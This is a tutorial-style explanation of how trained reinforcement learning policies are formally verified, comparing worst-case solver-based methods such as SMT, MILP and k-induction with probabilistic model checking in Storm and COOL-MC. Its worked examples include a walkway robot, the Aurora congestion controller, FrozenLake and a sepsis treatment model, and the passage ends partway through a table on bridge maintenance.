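# Worst-case or probabilistic: how to model a random environment when verifying reinforcement learning policies

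## What does it mean to treat the environment as choice or as chance?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by having it try actions in an environment, rating each outcome with a number, and adjusting the program so that later ratings are higher. The result is a policy, a function (usually a neural network) that picks an action in each state. Verifying a policy means proving a statement about how it behaves, for instance that a controller never steers its robot off a walkway. Test runs alone cannot prove this, because the failure may require a rare sequence of events that no test included.

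A policy works in a loop with its environment. It reads the current state and picks an action, then the environment moves to a new state, which the policy reads next. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) stresses that the policy's actions shape the states it meets later and that errors compound, so a policy that passes a check at every step can still end up somewhere unsafe after many steps. A proof of safety therefore has to cover whole runs, the sequences of states that the loop can produce.

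A fixed policy usually allows many different runs from the same starting state. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) uses the example of Aurora, a neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the Internet. Aurora takes statistics about recent packet loss and delay as input, then raises, keeps or lowers the sending rate. The same statistics always lead to the same decision, but its result can vary because other traffic competes for the same bandwidth. After an identical increase, all the packets may arrive or some may be lost.

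There are two established ways to model that open outcome. In the nondeterministic, or worst-case, treatment, any outcome in a stated set may occur, and no outcome has a probability. The set is called the disturbance set when the outcome is a noise value or another agent's move. The verifier searches for one bad run among all the runs the set permits. In the probabilistic treatment, each outcome has a stated probability, and the verifier computes the probability of a bad run. *Sequential Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter on planning, makes the same distinction between plans that work whatever nature does and plans that do best on average over many executions.

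### A robot on a walkway

A small system is enough to compare the two. A robot moves along a walkway and tries to keep to a line. Its offset from the line is 0, 1 or 2, and at 3 it falls and stays down. In each step, the policy first reduces the offset by 1 if it is above 0, and then a gust of wind may add 2. The robot starts on the line, at offset 0.

| Offset at the start of the step | After the policy's correction | Next offset without a gust | Next offset with a gust |
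|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 (fall) |

The robot falls only if a gust strikes it at offset 2 (the last row). It can be at offset 2 only if a gust also struck in the previous step, so it falls exactly when two gusts come in a row.

The worst-case model allows a gust at any step, so its disturbance set is always {0, 2}. In the probabilistic model, a gust occurs with probability 0.01 at each step, independently of the other steps. The policy, walkway and wind are otherwise the same. We can use the worst-case model to check whether a fall is possible, and the probabilistic model to calculate how likely one is.

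### Relations, distributions and chains

A transition relation lists which states can follow which. For a trained policy, Amir and colleagues include a pair of states (x, y) in the relation if the policy, given x, picks an action after which the environment can move to y. On the walkway, only offsets 1 and 3 can follow offset 2. A transition distribution also gives the probability of each next state. From offset 2, it gives probability 0.99 to offset 1 and 0.01 to offset 3. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability, here {1, 3}.

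Taking the support of the distributions in every state gives the relation. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models* (2017) defines a path this way, as a sequence of states in which every step has positive probability. The relation does not determine the distributions, because raising the gust probability on the walkway from 0.01 to 0.3 would leave the relation unchanged.

A Markov chain is a system whose next state comes from a distribution that depends only on the current state. It has a set of states, an initial state and a function P(s, s′) that gives the probability of moving from s to s′, with the probabilities out of each state adding up to 1. The probabilistic walkway is a Markov chain because the distribution of the robot's next state from offset 1 is the same however it got there. Modelling a real environment this way assumes that its history doesn't affect the next state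 once the current state is known. If the wind came in stormy spells of many steps, the offset alone would no longer determine the probabilities, and the modeller would have to add the weather to the state. Amir and colleagues' model of Aurora does something similar by including in each state a window of statistics from the most recent rate decisions.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), someone chooses one of the actions available in each state, and chance then decides the next state according to a probability distribution that depends on the state and the action. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, explain MDPs with Orchard, a children's game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the trees. A die decides most of what happens. If it shows a fruit, the player takes that fruit, and if it shows the raven, the bird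 moves a step closer. The player can choose which fruit to take only when the die shows a basket.

A rule such as "take from the fullest tree" settles that choice in advance, and the game becomes a Markov chain, which Volk and colleagues define as an MDP with one choice per state. When a policy fixes every choice in an MDP, the result is called the induced Markov chain. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, builds this chain for a sepsis treatment policy in an MDP derived from about 17,000 patient records. The tool, COOL-MC, builds only the states that the trained policy can reach, so the chain can be small enough to check even when the full MDP is too large.

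The policy may be random too. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) deals with policies that assign a probability to each action, and leaves aside randomness in perception and in the environment's response. In an MDP such a policy still induces a Markov chain, because one can weight the outcomes of each action by the probability of the action. The network outputs these action probabilities, so nobody has to estimate them, unlike the probabilities for the wind.

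### Who settles the remaining choices

Some choices in a model can remain open after the policy is fixed. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), which describes one of the main tools for computing such probabilities, mentions that these choices can represent an adversarial environment or parts of a design that the modeller has deliberately left unspecified.

A model with open choices has no single probability of failure. Lynch, Saias and Segala illustrate this in *Proving Time Bounds for Randomized Distributed Algorithms* with a system of three states. From the first state, the system can take either of two steps. One leads to the second state with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 1/3, and both otherwise lead to the third state. The probability of reaching the second state therefore depends on which step is taken, which the model does not specify. An adversary is a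 rule that resolves each open choice based on the run so far. Lynch and colleagues explain that the name comes from picturing this rule as an opponent trying to thwart the system, but an adversary can be harmless. For example, "a gust at every tenth step" is an adversary for the worst-case walkway, and under it the robot never falls. A worst-case proof has to cover every adversary the model allows, including this one.

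What an adversary may know also matters. Suppose two processes each have a fair coin. If both always flip, the probability that the first gets heads and the second tails is 1/4. But an adversary that sees the first result can let the second process flip only after heads, and then the probability is 1/2 among the runs in which both coins are flipped. Lynch and colleagues use this example to warn about independence, because both coins are fair and the dependence comes entirely from the scheduling. Seeing earlier results gives an adversary extra power only if the model contains some chance. With a deterministic policy, a known starting state and no probabilities in the model, an adversary could work out the whole run beforehand.

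The word "nondeterministic" also has a wider use. In research on automated planning, *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) applies it to any uncertainty about the effects of actions, so it covers both stochastic and adversarial environments. For verifying a fixed policy, the useful sense is the narrow one, in which the outcome is open and has no probability.

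### Safety and liveness

The statements to prove fall into two classes, safety and liveness, which Lamport named in 1977 in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually does. For the walkway, "the offset never reaches 3" is a safety property, and "the robot eventually stands on its line again after a gust" is a liveness property.

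Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction between safety and liveness exact. If a run violates a safety property, there is an identifiable point after which no continuation can repair the damage. A liveness property has no such point, because every finite beginning has some continuation in which the property holds. A finite run can therefore refute a safety claim but never, by itself, a liveness claim. For example, a robot's fall at step 40 refutes the claim that it never falls, but 40 steps off its line don't refute the claim that it eventually returns.

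Practical specifications often mix safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must never enter the conference room while the room is busy (safety), and must visit the break room at some point and both offices again and again (liveness).

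### Three sources of uncertainty

Whether an outcome should enter the model as choice or as chance depends largely on why it is uncertain.

Probabilities are easiest to justify when the randomness is physical. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Badings, Simão et al., 2023) describes an autonomous car that repeatedly accelerates with the same force but never reaches quite the same speed, because of small effects that nobody can determine accurately enough. The literature calls this aleatoric uncertainty. More measurement will not remove it, but repetition reveals how often each speed occurs. A probability distribution records those frequencies, whereas a disturbance set would keep only the range of speeds. Badings and colleagues concede that the boundary of this category is debatable, because they call uncertainty "irreducible" when nobody could realistically gather the missing knowledge.

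Ignorance of the true dynamics is a different kind of uncertainty, called epistemic uncertainty. For example, a car's mass might be fixed but known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg, and a better scale would reveal it. Badings and colleagues argue that without information on which masses are more likely, there is no logical justification for assigning a probability to the car's behaviour. A claim that holds for every mass in the range needs no such information, so the natural approach is to model the mass as a set of possible values. However, a model that lets the environment choose a new mass at every step also includes runs in which the car is light one second and heavy the next, and it may report a failure that no real car could have. Someone who knows how likely each mass is, perhaps from factory records, can use a distribution instead, as is routine in Bayesian methods.

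Often the probabilities themselves are uncertain. The sepsis model draws on thousands of patient records, but frequencies from finite data are still estimates. An interval MDP represents each transition probability as an interval and lets an adversary pick values within it. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, found that much depends on whether an interval includes zero. If it does, the transition may be impossible, so it is uncertain which transitions can occur as well as how probable they are, and verification becomes more like a game.

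The remaining source is other decision-makers, such as drivers, pedestrians and rival senders on the same network. Their moves may depend on what they want and what they observe, including how the policy behaves, so frequencies recorded with one controller may not hold for its successor. Models with an opponent treat these moves as choices. In a stochastic game, which Badings and colleagues describe as an MDP with one or more adversaries added, each player controls the actions in certain states, and a single well-placed choice by the opponent can keep the system from its goal forever. But few pedestrians are trying to cause an accident, and the planning paper on fairness notes that it is often reasonable to require success only under additional assumptions about the environment.

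The gust on the walkway could come from any of these sources. With years of wind records from the site, 0.01 is an estimate of a physical frequency. At a new site with no records, it is a guess. If the "gust" is really a passer-by who bumps into the robot, 0.01 stands for somebody's decision. The assumption of independence deserves as much scrutiny as the number, because the robot falls only when one gust comes directly after another. Wind that has just gusted may well gust again, and a passer-by who is still in the way may well bump into the robot again.

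## How does a solver check a policy against every allowed environment?

A worst-case verifier has to cover every run that the disturbance set permits. The walkway has 1,024 possible gust sequences over ten steps, and it would have infinitely many if a gust could have any strength between 0 and 2. Instead of trying the runs one by one, solver-based tools describe an unknown run by a list of constraints, called a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) query, and pass it to a solver. The solver either finds values that satisfy every constraint (SAT) or proves that no such values exist (UNSAT).

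One constraint requires the run to fail, for instance by the robot reaching offset 3. SAT therefore means that some permitted run fails, and the values the solver returns describe that run, which is called a counterexample. UNSAT is the desired result, because it means that no permitted run fails.

### From network to constraints

A trained network's weights are fixed, so each neuron's weighted sum of its inputs is linear and easy for a solver to handle. The activation function applied to that sum is harder. It is most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which outputs 0 when the sum z is negative and z otherwise. Once the solver has determined which case holds for every ReLU, only linear constraints remain. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, so a solver is practical only if it can rule out many of them at once.

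The walkway policy needs a single ReLU. For an offset x below 3, the offset after the correction is max(0, x − 1), so offsets 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 0 and 1.

Some tools use mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) instead of SMT. In MILP, every constraint is a linear equation or inequality, and some variables must be whole numbers. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, write y = max(0, z), for a sum z that lies between known bounds l and u, as four inequalities with a switch δ that is either 0 or 1:

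y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·δ,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

With δ = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z. With δ = 0, the first and third force y = 0. On the walkway, z = x − 1 is between −1 and 1. At offset 2, z = 1, so y must be at least 1. The third inequality allows this only if δ = 1, which gives y = 1. Tighter bounds l and u make the problem easier to solve. If l is 0 or more, the ReLU is always active and needs no switch.

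### One copy of the network per step

A policy acts many times in a run, so the query contains one copy of the network for each time step. The copies have the same weights but separate variables for their inputs and outputs. For step i on the walkway, the constraints are:

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| yᵢ = max(0, xᵢ − 1) | The policy corrects the offset xᵢ to yᵢ |
| xᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ + wᵢ | The gust wᵢ produces the next offset |
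| wᵢ ∈ {0, 2} | The gust belongs to the disturbance set |

The second constraint links the copies, because the offset that comes out of one step goes into the next. (A robot that has fallen stays down, but the query can ignore this, since the search is over once the robot falls.)

The gust wᵢ is a free variable in the query, so the solver may give it any value in the disturbance set. This makes the gust a worst-case choice, because the solver needs only one combination of gusts that brings the robot down, however rarely that combination occurs. The solver also picks all the gusts of a run together, so an early gust can put the robot in a state where a later one brings it down.

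The modeller also decides how many free variables to use. For the car of fixed but unknown mass, all the steps should share one free variable, so the solver must find a single mass at which the car fails. A separate variable for each step would let the mass change during the run.

### Searching for a bad run

Bounded model checking looks for a bad run of at most k steps. Write I(x) for "x is an initial state", T(x, x′) for "x′ can follow x" and B(x) for "x is bad". The query is

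I(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₀) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Each T contains a copy of the network, the environment's move and that step's free disturbance.

In the walkway example, x₀ = 0 and a state is bad if its offset is 3 or more. For k = 1, the query is UNSAT because x₁ equals w₀, which cannot exceed 2. For k = 2, the solver can set w₀ = 2, which gives x₁ = 2 and y₁ = 1. Setting w₁ = 2 then gives x₂ = 3, so the query is SAT, and the counterexample is two gusts in a row.

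An UNSAT result covers only k steps. If gusts had strength 1.5 instead of 2, the queries would be UNSAT for k = 1, 2 and 3. But a gust at every step would still move the robot to offsets 1.5, 2, 2.5 and then 3, so it would fall at the fourth step.

### Proving safety for runs of any length

A method called k-induction removes the limit on length. It first uses bounded model checking to show that the first k states of every run are good. A second query then asks whether k good states in a row can lead into a bad one:

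T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬B(x₀) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(xₖ₋₁) ∧ B(xₖ)

Here ¬ means "not". The condition I(x₀) is missing, so the good states may begin anywhere. If both queries are UNSAT, no run of any length reaches a bad state, because the first bad state of a run would have k good states just before it. If the second query is SAT, the result may be inconclusive, because the solver may have started from a state that no actual run reaches. The usual remedy is a larger k, which requires a longer stretch of good states and so excludes more of these unreachable starting states.

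Suppose the modeller now assumes that two gusts never come in a row, which adds the constraint wᵢ + wᵢ₊₁ ≤ 2 for every pair of consecutive steps. With k = 1 the induction query is still SAT, because the solver can start the robot at offset 2 and apply a gust. The query covers only one step, so it has no pair of steps that the new constraint could restrict.

With k = 2, the solver has to find good offsets x₀ and x₁ followed by a fall at x₂. The robot can fall only from offset 2, and only a gust can put it there, so w₀ and w₁ must both be 2. They add up to 4, which the constraint forbids, so the query is UNSAT. The first two states of every run are also good, since the robot starts at 0 and is at 0 or 2 one step later, so the robot never falls under this assumption.

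With the same policy and walkway, adding a one-line assumption about the wind changes the solver's result from a two-step counterexample to a proof for runs of any length. The solver cannot check whether real wind satisfies that assumption. It is false in the probabilistic version of the walkway, where gusts strike in both of any two given consecutive steps with probability 0.0001. Anyone who relies on such a proof should therefore check its assumptions about the environment at least as closely as the solver checks the network.

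Assumptions can also contradict each other. If a modeller mistakenly requires every gust to be at least 1 and at most 0, the solver returns UNSAT for any claim, because no run satisfies the constraints. A simple safeguard is to run the query once without the condition that something goes wrong, which should return SAT.

### Aurora and whiRL 2.0

Amir and colleagues applied k-induction to trained network controllers in 2021 with a tool called whiRL 2.0. Its predecessor, whiRL 1.0, used bounded model checking and could find violations, but it could prove their absence only for very short runs. The newer tool alternates between bounded model checking and k-induction queries, raising k until it finds a violation, proves there is none, or runs out of time. It sends the queries to Marabou, an SMT-based solver built for neural networks. The transition relation may be nondeterministic.

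Their main case was Aurora, the controller that sets how fast a computer sends data. Its network is small, with 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs and one output. A positive output raises the sending rate and a negative output lowers it. The inputs are three statistics for each of the last ten rate decisions:

- the latency gradient, which is how fast the packet delay is changing
- the latency ratio, which is the average delay divided by the smallest delay so far
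- the sending ratio, which is the rate at which packets leave divided by the rate at which they arrive

After each decision, three new numbers replace the oldest three in the network's input. Amir and colleagues therefore add constraints that make consecutive inputs agree on the nine decisions they share. Without these constraints, the solver could give the network a different history at every step.

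They wanted to prove two liveness properties: that Aurora eventually raises its rate if network conditions stay excellent, and that it eventually lowers its rate if they stay poor. With G(x) for "x is a good state", meaning one in which Aurora makes the desired change, the query is

T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ)

If the query is UNSAT, the system makes the desired decision at least once in every k consecutive states. This is stronger than liveness, which only requires the decision to come eventually. A system with no fixed limit on the wait can satisfy liveness, but it fails this test for every k.

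The solver proved the property for excellent conditions with k = 2 in a few seconds. The property for poor conditions needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours on a six-core desktop computer. Two copies of the network contain 96 ReLUs and five copies contain 240, so the number of possible case combinations rises from 2⁹⁶ to 2²⁴⁰.

In both proofs, the definitions of "excellent" and "poor" conditions keep the latency gradient within a small margin ε of zero and the latency ratio between 1 and 1 + ε. Excellent conditions also require a sending ratio of exactly 1, and poor conditions a sending ratio of at least 2, which means packets arrive at no more than half the rate at which they are sent. This combination of heavy loss and low delay is typical of networks with very little buffer space, which drop excess packets instead of holding them. Neither proof covers a connection that loses a third of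 its packets, which has a sending ratio of 1.5, or a congested network in which packets queue up and delays grow.

The liveness proof for excellent conditions shows only that Aurora raises its rate at least once in every two decisions, so Aurora can still lower its rate on the other decision. An earlier study with whiRL 1.0 found that it sometimes does lower its rate in excellent conditions, which violates a safety property.

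Amir and colleagues obtained a similar conditional proof for Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of streamed video. Assuming that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download, they proved that Pensieve never requests the next piece in high definition under poor conditions. For DeepRM, a scheduler for computing jobs, they left the inputs for current resource use free, so the proof covered every load. It exposed a flaw in the policy, which always prefers starting the second job to waiting when all the jobs in the queue are identical, even if no resources are available.

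### Branching time

The queries so far concern single runs, but Akintunde and colleagues use computation tree logic (CTL), a branching-time logic whose claims can combine "for all next states" with "for some next state". In their bounded version, AXᵏ φ means that φ holds after k steps on every run, and EXᵏ φ means that φ holds after k steps on at least one run.

For example, AX¹ EX² (x < 1) is true at the start of the walkway. It means that whatever the wind does in the first step, the robot can be back on its line two steps later. If a gust pushes it to offset 2, two calm steps bring it through 1 to 0. The environment is an opponent in the AX part but may be helpful in the EX part, and a search for a single bad run cannot express this combination.

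Akintunde and colleagues proved that reachability is undecidable without a bound on the number of steps. No algorithm can tell for every such system whether it eventually reaches a given set of states, even if the environment is deterministic. Their proof builds a system that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Two real numbers in the state hold the contents of the machine's tape to the left and right of its reading head, and simple arithmetic on their digits moves the head. An algorithm that decided whether the system reaches its accepting state would also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible. A tool that keeps raising the bound k may therefore never reach an answer, so tools of this kind have a time limit.

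Bounded claims are decidable, but checking them can take a great deal of computation. Checking bounded CTL claims is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The known upper bound is coNExpTime, which allows for exponentially large encodings. The size of the query depends on the form of the claim. A single bad run refutes "every run is safe", so that query grows only in proportion to the number of steps, k. To refute "some run reaches the goal", the solver has to show that every run misses it. If the environment has b possible moves per step, the encoding may need bᵏ copies.

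The method also assumes that the environment has a finite number of moves. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the researchers replaced the pilot's continuous range of accelerations with at most three values. A proof then covers only those values, whereas a proof using a free real-valued variable would cover the whole range. Counterexamples remain valid, because the pilot could choose any of those values. In one counterexample, the aircraft sinks at 22.5 feet per second towards an intruder 129 feet below. After three seconds the gap is under 98 feet, inside the 100-foot danger zone, although the network advised a climb at every step.

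### The frozen lake

The same researchers later tested their tool on a small version of FrozenLake, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. An agent must cross a grid of nine tiles from one corner to the opposite corner without falling into either of two holes. The ice is slippery, so the agent may move in the chosen direction or to the left or right of it. The policy network has 9 inputs, two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs each, and 4 outputs.

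They checked two claims for k up to 10: that the agent avoids the holes for k steps, and that it also stands on the goal at step k. They encoded each query either as a single MILP or as separate, smaller programs for the different sequences of slips. The table gives the times in seconds.

| k | No hole, single program | No hole, separate programs | Goal at step k, single program | Goal at step k, separate programs |
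|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 241 | 1.16 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 3,476 | 10.3 | 8.70 | 0.35 |
| 10 | over 1 hour | 111 | 31.0 | 0.38 |

The first claim held at every k, and the second failed. Counterexamples were quick to find because one bad run is enough, while proofs took longer as k grew. The single program was slow because its bounds have to cover all three possible next tiles together, and they become looser with each step. With a separate program for each sequence of slips, the next tile is known exactly, so simple bounds ruled out every sequence in the safety check without the MILP solver.

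We learn little about the policy from the failure of the second claim. If an agent that slides into the edge of the grid stays where it is, as in the standard game, then every move it can choose in its starting corner may leave it there. In the worst case, it stays in the corner forever, so no policy could guarantee reaching the goal by any deadline.

### What later tools add

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extends the worst-case approach to several agents at once and to networks that carry memory from one step to the next. Its procedures accept any claim in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for properties of whole runs, with or without a bound on the number of steps. The general problem is still undecidable, so the procedures may return "unknown" for unbounded claims.

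One of their techniques searches for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state and can then repeat the same loop forever. A lasso can refute a liveness claim with a finite amount of information. For example, one such claim is that the robot eventually returns to its line after a gust. A gust in every second step still satisfies the assumption that two gusts never come in a row, but it takes the robot from 0 to 2, then to 1, and then back and forth between 2 and 1 forever. The assumption that prevents a fall is therefore too weak to guarantee a return. Two calm steps after each gust would be enough.

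To verify safety, Hosseini and colleagues also search for an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains all the initial ones and that no permitted move can leave. If every state in the set is good, the system is safe forever. In the walkway example, we can extend the state to record whether the last step brought a gust. The invariant then contains offsets 0 and 1 after a calm step and offset 2 after a gust. From offset 2, the next step must be calm and leads to offset 1, while from offsets 0 and 1 the robot can reach only 0 or 2.

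Much of the gain in speed comes from combining a fast method with an exact one. The fast method passes intervals forward through the network and through time, which over-approximates the possible values and can be very loose. In a small example from the paper, the upper bound on the network's output grows from 1 to 2 to 3 over three steps, although the true output is always 0. But these intervals often show that a ReLU must be active or inactive, and an exact MILP then handles the ReLUs that remain undecided. On bounded claims, the paper reports shorter times than earlier tools in every test, by up to a factor of ten.

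Predicate abstraction is a different approach that groups together states with the same chosen properties. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann) extends it from nondeterministic to probabilistic systems.

Because a proof depends on its assumptions, it is useful to know how far they can be relaxed before the proof fails. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) presents Reinfier, a tool that searches for these breakpoints. The user writes a script with one part for the assumptions (for instance, that the state rises by at most 0.5 after a positive action) and another for the required behaviour. The user can leave a number in the script open, and Reinfier repeats the verification with different values to find where the result changes.

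On the walkway, the open number could be the strength of the gusts, which may now come at any time. Gusts in every step can make the robot fall within k steps if their strength is at least 1 + 2/k. The breakpoint is 2 for two-step runs, 1.5 for four steps and 1.2 for ten. For runs of unlimited length, it is 1, the amount the policy corrects in each step. K-induction proves safety up to that strength with k = 1. A search that used only two-step queries would accept gusts almost twice as strong as the robot can withstand.

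## How does a probabilistic model checker compute the risk of a trained policy?

A probabilistic model checker calculates the probability of a bad run from the policy's induced Markov chain. A tool first builds this chain by running the policy's network, and the model checker then solves a set of equations for the chain.

### Building the chain

The modeller first describes the environment as an MDP, usually in the input language of PRISM, a long-established model checker. Storm reads the same language. Each command gives a condition, an action, and the possible outcomes with their probabilities. Suppose the walkway robot can either correct its offset or stay where it is. At offset 2, the commands are:

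```
[correct] x=2 -> 0.99:(x'=1) + 0.01:(x'=3);
[stay]    x=2 -> 0.99:(x'=2) + 0.01:(x'=3);
```

Here x is the current offset, x' is the next one, and 3 again means a fall. The commands leave the choice between correcting and staying open, and the policy has to settle it. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, connected trained policies to Storm with a callback, a function that runs the network whenever the model builder reaches a new state. The construction has four steps:

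1. Start in the initial state.
2. Run the network on that state to get its action.
3. Add every state that this action can lead to, with its probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new state until there are none left.

The walkway policy always corrects. From offset 0, the builder adds offset 2 and a loop back to 0. From offset 2, it adds 1 and 3. Offset 1 leads only to 0 and 2, which are already in the chain, and offset 3 is a fall, where the builder stops. The finished chain has four states and no transitions from the "stay" commands.

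When a network picks an action that the model does not allow in the current state, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. The result therefore describes the network together with this rule, and it applies to the deployed system only if that system handles forbidden actions the same way.

### The equations

Let xₛ be the probability of ever reaching a bad state from state s. These values satisfy three rules:

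- xₛ = 1 if s is bad
- xₛ = 0 if no path leads from s to a bad state
- xₛ = Σ P(s, s′) · xₛ′ for every other state, where the sum runs over all next states s′

Under the last rule, the risk in a state is the average of the risks in its possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The middle rule is necessary because a safe state that only loops back to itself would otherwise give the equation x = x, which any number satisfies. The model checker finds such states by searching the graph of transitions, without any arithmetic.

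For the walkway, x₃ = 1 and the other equations are:

x₀ = 0.99x₀ + 0.01x₂
x₁ = 0.99x₀ + 0.01x₂
x₂ = 0.99x₁ + 0.01

The first equation simplifies to x₀ = x₂, and x₁ equals x₀ because both have the same right-hand side. Substituting both into the third equation gives x₀ = 0.99x₀ + 0.01, so x₀ = 1. The robot is certain to fall eventually, because two gusts in a row must come if it keeps walking forever.

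For a robot that walks for a limited time, a more useful number is the probability of a fall within n steps. Write fₙ(s) for this probability from state s. With no steps left, f₀(s) is 1 if s is bad and 0 otherwise. For n of 1 or more, fₙ(s) is still 1 in a bad state, and in every other state

fₙ(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · fₙ₋₁(s′)

Each round of calculation uses only the results of the round before. Offsets 0 and 1 always have the same value, so they can share a column:

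| Steps n | From offset 0 or 1 | From offset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.000199 | 0.010099 |
| 4 | 0.000298 | 0.010197 |
| 100 | 0.009756 | 0.019562 |

For example, the value for three steps from offset 0 is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000199. If the robot starts on its line, its probability of falling within 100 steps is about 0.98%. This agrees with a rough estimate. There are 99 pairs of consecutive steps, and each has a 0.0001 probability of two gusts, which adds up to 0.99%. The exact probability is slightly lower because this sum counts some runs more than once. The probability of falling rises to 9.4% over 1,000 steps and 63% over 10,000 steps.

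The expected time to a fall follows from similar equations. Let Eₛ be the expected number of steps from offset s, and let p be the probability of a gust. Each step adds 1 to the count:

E₀ = 1 + (1 − p)E₀ + pE₂
E₂ = 1 + (1 − p)E₁

Again E₁ = E₀. The first equation gives E₀ = 1/p + E₂, and substituting the second gives E₀ = 1/p + 1 + (1 − p)E₀. Therefore pE₀ = (1 + p)/p, and

E₀ = (1 + p)/p²

With p = 0.01, this is 1.01/0.0001 = 10,100 steps. Storm computes such values as the expected total reward until the event occurs, with a reward of 1 for each step.

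### Value iteration

The equations for four states are easy to solve by hand, but a chain with a million states has up to a million equations. A common way to solve them is value iteration, which repeats the step-by-step calculation above until the values hardly change. The values rise towards the probability of ever reaching a bad state.

The remaining error can be much larger than the change in the latest round. On the walkway, each round adds less than 0.0001. A program that stopped once the change fell below 10⁻⁶ would run for about 46,000 rounds and report a probability of about 0.99, although the correct value is 1. Searching the graph beforehand for states from which a fall is certain avoids the error in this case. More generally, the program can also calculate an upper bound and stop only when the two bounds are close. Optimistic value iteration, one of the methods in Storm, works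 this way.

Volk and colleagues show how the precision setting changes Storm's result for Orchard, a children's game. Under the best strategy, the players' computed probability of winning is 0.6314 at the default precision of 10⁻⁶, but 0.5815 at a precision of 0.1. In papers, calling such results "exact" usually means that the calculation covers every run of the model, up to this kind of numerical error.

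### Stating the property

Storm needs the property in a formal language. The usual choice is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which replaces CTL's "on every run" and "on at least one run" with a bound on probability. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives two examples for a robot:

- P≤0.01(◊ collision): the robot ever collides with probability at most 0.01.
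- P≥0.99(¬collision U goal): with probability at least 0.99, the robot reaches its goal and does not collide on the way.

The symbol ◊ means "eventually" and U means "until". If nothing else in the world moves, a robot that never moves satisfies the first formula but not the second. A specification that mentions only collisions may therefore accept a useless policy.

A number after ◊ limits the number of steps. The walkway satisfies P≤0.01(◊≤100 fall) because the probability of a fall within 100 steps is 0.98%, which is below the limit of 1%. It would still satisfy the formula with 102 steps, but not with 103. A yes-or-no result doesn't show how close the system is to the limit, so users often have Storm compute the probability itself, written P=?. For an MDP whose choices no policy has fixed yet, Storm can compute the highest or lowest probability that any policy achieves.

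### Sepsis treatment

In the sepsis study's model, 716 states stand for groups of similar patients, and an extra initial state leads to them with probabilities taken from the admission records. Each of the 25 possible treatments combines one of five doses of fluids with one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The network receives 47 features of the patient's condition.

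Gross first had Storm analyse the full MDP. The best possible policy gives a survival probability of 87.51%, and the worst gives 63.3%. The trained policy also reaches 87.51%, which is not very surprising because the network first learned to imitate an optimal policy that Storm had computed, and later training replaced any suboptimal action with an optimal one. In this model, no treatment policy could reduce the probability of death below 12.49%.

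Other queries show how the policy reaches this figure. The probability that a patient survives without ever receiving either treatment is 21.6%. The probability that a patient at some point receives the maximum dose of fluids and no vasopressors is 54.1%, and for the maximum dose of both it is 10.3%. Gross also found that the input with the most influence on the network in 93.4% of states was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. The policy may therefore be continuing earlier doses more than responding to the patient's condition. If so, it could fail where past treatment and present condition are less closely linked than in the model.

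The induced chain keeps all 717 states but has only 35,045 transitions instead of 112,821. The underlying records date from 2001 to 2012. Gross repeats the warning from the benchmark's creators that nobody should use the benchmark to guide medical practice.

### Bridge maintenance

Following one policy saves much more in a larger model. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked a policy that maintains three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed), which drops by at most one level per year without maintenance. Every year, the policy chooses no work, minor maintenance, major maintenance or replacement for each bridge, within a shared budget that renews every four years.

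The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 50.9 million transitions. To calculate the probability of a bridge failure, COOL-MC built a chain with 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, less than half a percent of the full MDP's transitions. The table gives the results for four events.

| Event within 20 years | Probability | States in the chain | Total time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
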